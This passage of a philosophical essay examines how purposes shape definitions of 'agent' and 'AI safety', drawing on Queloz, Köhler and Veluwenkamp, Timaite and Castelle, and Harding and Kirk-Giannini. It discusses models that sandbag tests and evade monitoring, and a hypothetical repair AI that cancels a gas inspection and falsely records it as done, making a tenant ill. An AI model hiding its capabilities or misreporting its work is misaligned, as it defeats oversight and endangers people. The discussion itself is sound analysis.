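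Kaplan proposes tracking three things alongside loss: how capable a model is after training, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The ability to evade monitoring is much closer to a cause of harm than perplexity is. But someone would have to decide how to combine the four measures. Suppose that each one misses 30 per cent of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10 per cent of harmless ones, and that their errors are independent. If a model has to pause when any measure flags it, fewer than 1 in 100 dangerous models get through, but 34 per cent of harmless ones have to pause. If it has to pause only when all four flag it, almost no harmless models have to pause, but 76 per cent of dangerous ones get through.

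However, the errors are unlikely to be independent. A model that recognises tests and holds back could appear weak both in overall capability and at evading monitors. Reinforcement learning could produce such a model without lowering its loss. The policy of pausing when any measure flags a model would then miss dangerous models more often than calculated, and would be most likely to miss those best at hiding what they can do.

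## Who sets the purposes

People who define "agent" often have different aims. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, disagree about whether to base limits on perplexity, but both want limits that depend on how capable a model is. Suppose a city council runs 40 AI systems, and a resident asks how many of them are agents. The company that supplied them counts every system that uses tools over many steps and gets 25. A researcher who applies Carlsmith's profile gets one. A lawyer counts the systems that make decisions about residents without staff approval and gets nine. Each definition suits the person who used it, and none of the counts is wrong. But a newspaper that prints only one of them will influence what its readers think the council should do.

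If the purpose determines the definition, whoever chooses the purpose influences the conclusions. This makes the authority problem more pressing. The philosopher Matthieu Queloz, who raised it, asks why people should let a new or revised concept guide how they think and act. In their 2024 article *Conceptual Engineering*, Sebastian Köhler and Herman Veluwenkamp agree with him that consistency and precision are not enough to justify adopting a concept. A concept of a person could be more consistent than ours but permit infanticide, and its consistency would give us little reason to adopt it. Likewise, residents have little reason to accept a definition of "agent" just because any two inspectors would apply it the same way.

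### What four groups want from "agent"

Alignment researchers want to foresee harm, so they need a definition that separates systems that might work against their operators from those that won't. They know more than most people about how models behave. But some of them work for the companies whose systems the definition would cover, and many focus mainly on the worst outcomes. A program that wrongly stops someone's housing benefit need not be strategically aware, so Carlsmith's profile could leave it out.

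AI companies use the word "agent" to sell products. Timaite and Castelle note in *Agents without Agency* that Google introduced Gemini 2.0 in 2024 as a model for the "new agentic era", and that Sam Altman has written about AI agents joining the workforce as virtual employees. A company can want a broad definition of "agent" for advertising and a narrow one to keep its products off a register of dangerous systems.

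Regulators need definitions that are easy to apply, so they may choose a marker such as training computation over something closer to the danger. Unlike the other groups, they can make people follow their definition. But van de Poel argues that governments in a liberal democracy should not redesign generic concepts. Disagreements about a word like "liberty" belong in politics, and a government that tried to end them with a definition would be authoritarian. A definition that applies only within one statute is less open to this objection than an order to rename a whole technology, such as the one about "Super Intelligence".

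People affected by AI systems want to know who made a decision, how to appeal it and who will pay if it was wrong. Few of them write research papers or sit on standards committees, so they have the least influence over definitions even though they may have the most at stake.

### The cancelled gas inspection

Suppose a letting company uses an AI system to manage repairs and instructs it to keep the tenants safe and stay within a monthly budget. When money runs short, the system cancels a gas inspection and records it as done. A leak then makes a tenant ill.

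A risk researcher wants to know whether this will happen again. Treating the system as an agent may give the best prediction, because the system pursued the budget target, found the easiest thing to drop and hid what it had done. If the researcher tests the system with another company's staff and it does the same thing, that is good evidence that the system is mostly the cause. "The agent decided to cancel the inspection" is then a useful summary of the findings.

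The letting company's lawyer can quote the same sentence to suggest that someone other than the company made the decision. In law, an agent is usually a person who acts on behalf of someone else, called the principal. The principal is generally responsible for what the agent does with that authority. But the program is not a legal person, so the tenant can't sue it, and it has no money. If the court takes the researcher's word "agent" to mean an independent decision-maker, it may excuse the company, the only party that could compensate the tenant.

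Air Canada made a similar argument in a case that a British Columbia tribunal decided in 2024. Its website chatbot had misinformed a passenger about discounted fares for bereaved travellers, and the airline said it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including the chatbot. The tribunal said this in effect treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. It rejected the argument and ordered the airline to pay the passenger.

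The researcher could write "the company's software cancelled the inspection" instead. This would help the tenant, but other users of the system most need to know that the software will hide a missed inspection to meet a target. The new wording would leave that out.

### The complaint about "increasing agency"

Timaite and Castelle think companies could use much of the current talk about AI agents as an excuse of this kind. In their paper for a 2025 conference on AI, ethics and society, they draw on sociology and linguistic anthropology to argue that agency is something people attribute to others in particular situations, rather than a property of an individual system. In some languages, such as Samoan, grammar can show whom a speaker regards as having acted, so anthropologists can study these attributions directly. In a recent study, some people who had talked to a chatbot regarded it as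 an agent and others did not.

They conclude that it makes no sense to say that the agency of AI systems is increasing, and quote the anthropologist Laura Ahearn's remark that "agency is not a quantity that can be measured". They add that such talk is convenient for companies that may later want to avoid blame for what their products do. They complain, for example, that a 2023 paper by Alan Chan and colleagues about the harms that AI agents could cause never defines agency directly, and instead characterises "increasing agency" by a mix of observable and unobservable properties. Writers at Google DeepMind and OpenAI have since cited the paper.

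Chan and colleagues could reply that they don't need a full definition to say that something is growing. Suppose the first version of a purchasing program requires a manager's approval for every payment, the second only for payments above £100, and the third for none. The amount the program can spend without approval has increased, and anyone can check this. That amount depends on what the manager allows as well as on the program, so it is a fact about a relationship, which is what Timaite and Castelle say agency is. Their claim that talk of an increase is nonsense is therefore too strong. Their objection is stronger against treating agency as a single overall quantity. If the third version also plans less far ahead than the first, it is unclear whether it has more agency, and Dung's account would rank neither above the other.

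Chan and colleagues could also say that a claim can be convenient for a company and still be true, and that they made theirs to warn people about harm. Calling a product highly agentic may also disadvantage its maker by inviting inspections. This is a fair defence of their motives, but a company's lawyer could still use their phrase.

Timaite and Castelle prefer to study how people come to treat an AI system as an agent that can be accountable for its actions, an approach that the sociologist Fabian Anicker and colleagues call the social licensing of agency. This approach could help the court in the gas case, because the court can refuse to treat the repair system as accountable. It would not help the researcher, because the system may cancel the next inspection whether or not anyone regards it as an agent.

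### Redefining "AI safety"

The name of a research field can also depend on somebody's purposes. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, use conceptual engineering to decide which research should count as AI safety. They say this matters because the boundaries of a field affect who gets funding and which experts politicians consult. They choose two purposes for the concept:

- (A) It should explain what makes the field's typical research programmes belong together.
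- (B) It should help to reduce the harm that AI systems cause.

They then compare three conceptions of AI safety research. Under the *Safety Conception*, a project is AI safety research if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. Under the *Catastrophic Conception*, the field exclusively or mainly concerns catastrophic harms from future systems. Under the *Engineering Conception*, the field is a branch of safety engineering, and a project belongs to the field only if it uses that discipline's methods, such as identifying hazards and estimating how likely they are.

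Harding and Kirk-Giannini think that many researchers would accept the Safety Conception if asked, but that they often talk and act as if one of the other conceptions were true. For example, Wikipedia's article on AI safety first mentions harmful consequences in general, then says the field is particularly concerned with existential risks.

For purpose (A), they argue that both narrower conceptions draw the field's boundaries arbitrarily. Most technical work uses existing models and would apply to large and small harms alike. A language model's hate speech and its instructions for making a bomb both come from the text it learned from. The Engineering Conception leaves out theoretical questions, such as whether intelligent agents would have reasons to seek power.

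For purpose (B), Harding and Kirk-Giannini imagine three research communities, one for each conception. The first chooses projects and consults experts purely by how much they can reduce harm. The other two do the same, but one considers only catastrophic harms from future systems and the other considers only engineering methods. Harding and Kirk-Giannini expect the first community to reduce harm most. They add that companies could use the Catastrophic Conception for "safety-washing", by talking about distant dangers while resisting effective regulation now.

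They conclude that the Safety Conception is best for both purposes. In practice, they want research on bias and research on catastrophe to appear at the same conferences, AI companies to stop having separate "ethics" and "safety" teams, and funders to accept projects that never mention catastrophe.

### Whether their purposes decide the result

Purpose (B) comes close to deciding it. Suppose a funder has ten grants. Let *c* be the harm that one grant prevents if it goes to work on future catastrophes, and *s* the harm that it prevents if it goes to work on present harms. The best results are

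- with a free choice of projects: 10 × max(*c*, *s*)
- with catastrophe projects only: 10*c*

An imaginary community that may fund anything, and always funds what reduces harm most, will reduce harm at least as much as one with fewer options. The Safety Conception therefore wins this comparison whatever *c* and *s* are, because that community already does what purpose (B) requires.

Real funders might use the broader concept differently, for example by dividing the grants equally. If *c* is 100 and *s* is 20, the divided grants prevent 600 units of harm and the narrow ones 1,000. If *c* is 20 and *s* is 100, the divided grants still prevent 600, but the narrow ones prevent only 200. The better label for the field therefore depends on how the two kinds of work compare and on how a label changes what people fund. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that catastrophe research would lose only its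 automatic priority under the broader label, and they suspect that it does not deserve more priority than other work. They also argue that each kind of research helps the other, which would raise the value of a mixed set of grants. These arguments are reasonable, but they do not measure *c* or *s*, and someone who thinks *c* is far larger could accept purpose (B) and still prefer the narrow label.

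Purpose (A) could more easily lead to a surprising answer, though the answer depends on which research programmes count as typical. Someone who started from theories about superintelligence would find that the Catastrophic Conception explains the list quite well.

Choosing harm as the main concern also leaves some people out. Harding and Kirk-Giannini say that questions about power, legitimacy and justice for people harmed by AI systems mostly fall outside AI safety on their conception. A tenant who wants the letting company to admit what it did may care more about justice than about the next tenant's safety. Even the question of who should set the purposes is largely about power and legitimacy. Because Harding and Kirk-Giannini list their purposes openly, a critic can at least see where to disagree.

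### Good reasons and fair procedures

Queloz answers the authority problem by appealing to concerns that people already have and would still endorse after reflection. If a concept serves one of those concerns, they have a reason to use it. This works well for inspectors, who want to find dangerous systems. It may fail for the letting company's owners if none of their concerns favours a definition that makes them liable.

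Köhler and Veluwenkamp don't think such people should have a veto. In their example, a community's concept of marriage excludes same-sex couples. There are decisive reasons to change the concept, but the change wouldn't serve any concern that one group in the community has. Köhler and Veluwenkamp think the community should change it anyway. On their account, a concept's function is whatever effect gives people good reason to have it, including moral reasons that some of them fail to see.

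They compare designing a concept to designing a knife. A knife's most important purpose should guide its design, but other considerations limit it. For example, even a very sharp knife must not contain toxic materials. A cook may also need one knife for filleting fish and a blunter one for children. Similarly, groups in different circumstances can have good reason to use different concepts. A society with AI may need a concept of responsibility that leaves no gaps when machines do harm, although an earlier society did not need one.

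This makes the context more important than the designer, but someone still has to judge which reasons are good. Köhler and Veluwenkamp assume that people can discover and weigh these reasons through ordinary moral argument. The letting company, the researcher and the tenant could all say they have done this and still disagree.

Köhler and Veluwenkamp address such disagreements with an idea from political philosophy. A government doesn't have to justify each tax on terms every taxpayer accepts, as long as it can justify the procedure that produced the tax. Similarly, people could accept a definition they dislike if it came from a fair procedure. Köhler and Veluwenkamp say philosophers still need to work out what such procedures would look like.

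Astronomers voted on the definition of "planet", and van de Poel says their profession gave them some authority over a term in their own field. Their decision changed little for anyone outside astronomy. A vote among alignment researchers on who is responsible for cancelled gas inspections would be much harder to defend, because tenants would have to live with the result.

### Deferring to people who know more

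O'Madagain suggests another source of authority. If a patient says he has rheumatism in his head and the doctor replies that rheumatism affects only the joints, the patient should adopt the doctor's concept. He should keep using it after the appointment, because the doctor's way of sorting illnesses supports better beliefs about them. Someone who refuses to defer because of a prejudice against the expert's social group commits what O'Madagain calls an epistemic injustice, a wrong done to a person as a knower.

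O'Madagain thinks people can gain this kind of knowledge through experience as well as study. People who have often faced racism will usually spot it faster and know more of its forms, so others should defer to them about what counts as racism. For AI, this gives the public a claim to authority that does not depend on technical training. Alignment researchers know more about which systems make plans, but they know less about which systems leave nobody to complain to than benefit claimants who have spent months appealing against an automated decision.

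Deferring to experts cannot settle which purpose should come first. A doctor knows what rheumatism is, but the patient decides whether the pain is bad enough to justify an operation. The people who know a subject best may also have the largest stake in the answer. An AI company usually knows more about its own model than any outsider, but the public would be unwise to let it decide alone whether the model is dangerous.

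### Steering people's concepts

Some conceptual engineers want to do more than publish arguments to spread their new concepts. Kitsik (2022), in *Epistemic Paternalism via Conceptual Engineering*, gives several examples. Rachel Sterken has recommended talking as if a word already had the desired meaning. Mark Pinder has described winning over influential users first, and Christian Nimtz thinks it may be enough to convince a few people whom others look to. Other people then pick up the new concept without hearing the case for it.

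Kitsik thinks these people could reasonably object even if the new concept is good for them. She compares them to a patient whose doctor wants them to agree to an operation, so the doctor tells them the chance of survival is 99 per cent and deliberately avoids mentioning the 1 per cent chance of dying. The doctor could have openly recommended the operation and explained why, which would have left the patient more control over the decision. Similarly, a conceptual engineer could tell people what a new concept is meant to do and let them refuse it. Kitsik says many well-known proposals, including Haslanger's, already work like this.

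Suppose an AI company trains its chatbot always to call itself a "tool" because it believes people trust chatbots too much. The company may well be right, but millions of users would come to think of the product differently without knowing that anyone had tried to change their minds. The word "tool" might also help the company in court. The company could instead have the chatbot explain, when a user asks, why it avoids the word "agent".

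One defence is that something will shape people's concepts anyway, so it might as well be someone who means well. Kitsik answers that conceptual engineers can also teach people how words direct their thinking, and then give reasons for their suggestions. Another defence is that many people would rather not spend time on such questions. Kitsik replies that engineers can't assume this of everyone. She treats the objection as one that stronger reasons could outweigh, and admits that persuasion has limits. Nobody can argue with a whole population, and someone who agrees to use a word in a new way may keep drawing conclusions from its old meaning.

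### Uses that designers did not intend

Even an honest designer who consults everyone cannot control what people later do with a concept. In *Conceptual affordances*, Marchiori (2025) borrows the term "affordances" from psychology and design, where it means the actions an object makes possible for a particular user in a particular setting. A chair is for sitting on, but it also lets you reach a high shelf or prop open a door. Marchiori argues that concepts have affordances too, and that conceptual engineers should consider them alongside a concept's intended function.

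Marchiori's most surprising example is the concept of a hole. Philosophers had studied what holes are as a question of pure metaphysics. Then, in a disputed US presidential election, some voting machines failed to punch completely through the ballots, and lawyers had to argue about what counted as a hole. She concludes that designers should assume any concept may eventually affect the wider public.

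The terms "fake news" and "disinformation" both refer to the spread of false information. But "fake news" encourages people to distrust and discredit their opponents, while "disinformation" makes it easier to look for someone to blame and to think about regulation. Marchiori suggests using such differences to choose between concepts that serve their main purpose equally well.

The word "agent" makes the excuse possible in the gas case, even if researchers only meant it to help with prediction. "Planning software" would convey much of what researchers need to say and make it harder to forget that a company chose to run the software. Designers can't foresee every misuse, but before they publish a definition they could ask who would benefit from misreading it.

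### Stating the purpose beside the definition

One response to these difficulties is to keep several definitions and state each one's purpose beside it. Van de Poel's account suggests this could work because specific concepts for different jobs can coexist, whereas rival interpretations of one generic concept often contradict each other. In the gas case, the researcher could define "agent" in the report as a system that plans towards a target and adapts when someone blocks it, "for predicting behaviour, not for assigning responsibility". The court could use "operator" for whoever put the system to work and could have stopped it. The researcher could then say that the agent hid the missed inspection, and the court could still hold the operator liable.

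Stating a purpose also lets critics check whether it is being met. If the council says that its list of agents exists to help residents appeal, a critic can look for automated decisions that residents had no way to challenge. This works even against someone who hides their real purpose. The officials who tried to redefine "torture" would hardly have admitted that they wanted to avoid accusations. But if they had said the new definition was meant to protect prisoners, anyone could have pointed out that it did the opposite.

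Headlines and quotations will sometimes leave out the stated purpose, as they leave out definitions, but the tenant's lawyer could at least point to the full report. Lawmakers could also make whoever deploys a system responsible for the harm it does, whether or not it counts as an agent. That would remove much of the letting company's temptation to call its software an agent.

If there are several definitions, a company could also choose the one that suits it, for example by describing its product as an agent to investors and as a simple tool to inspectors. A regulator can prevent this by fixing which definition applies to each decision and requiring the company to report how its product is classified under all of them.

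But some decisions allow only one answer. If the council can inspect only five systems this year, it has to choose which ones, even if it publishes all three lists. The lawyer's list has nine systems, and the researcher's single system may not be among them. The council has to decide whether an unlikely disaster matters more than wrong decisions that happen every week. Elected councillors have a better claim to make that choice than the supplier or the researcher, because residents can vote them out. But councillors who see only one list may not realise there is a choice.
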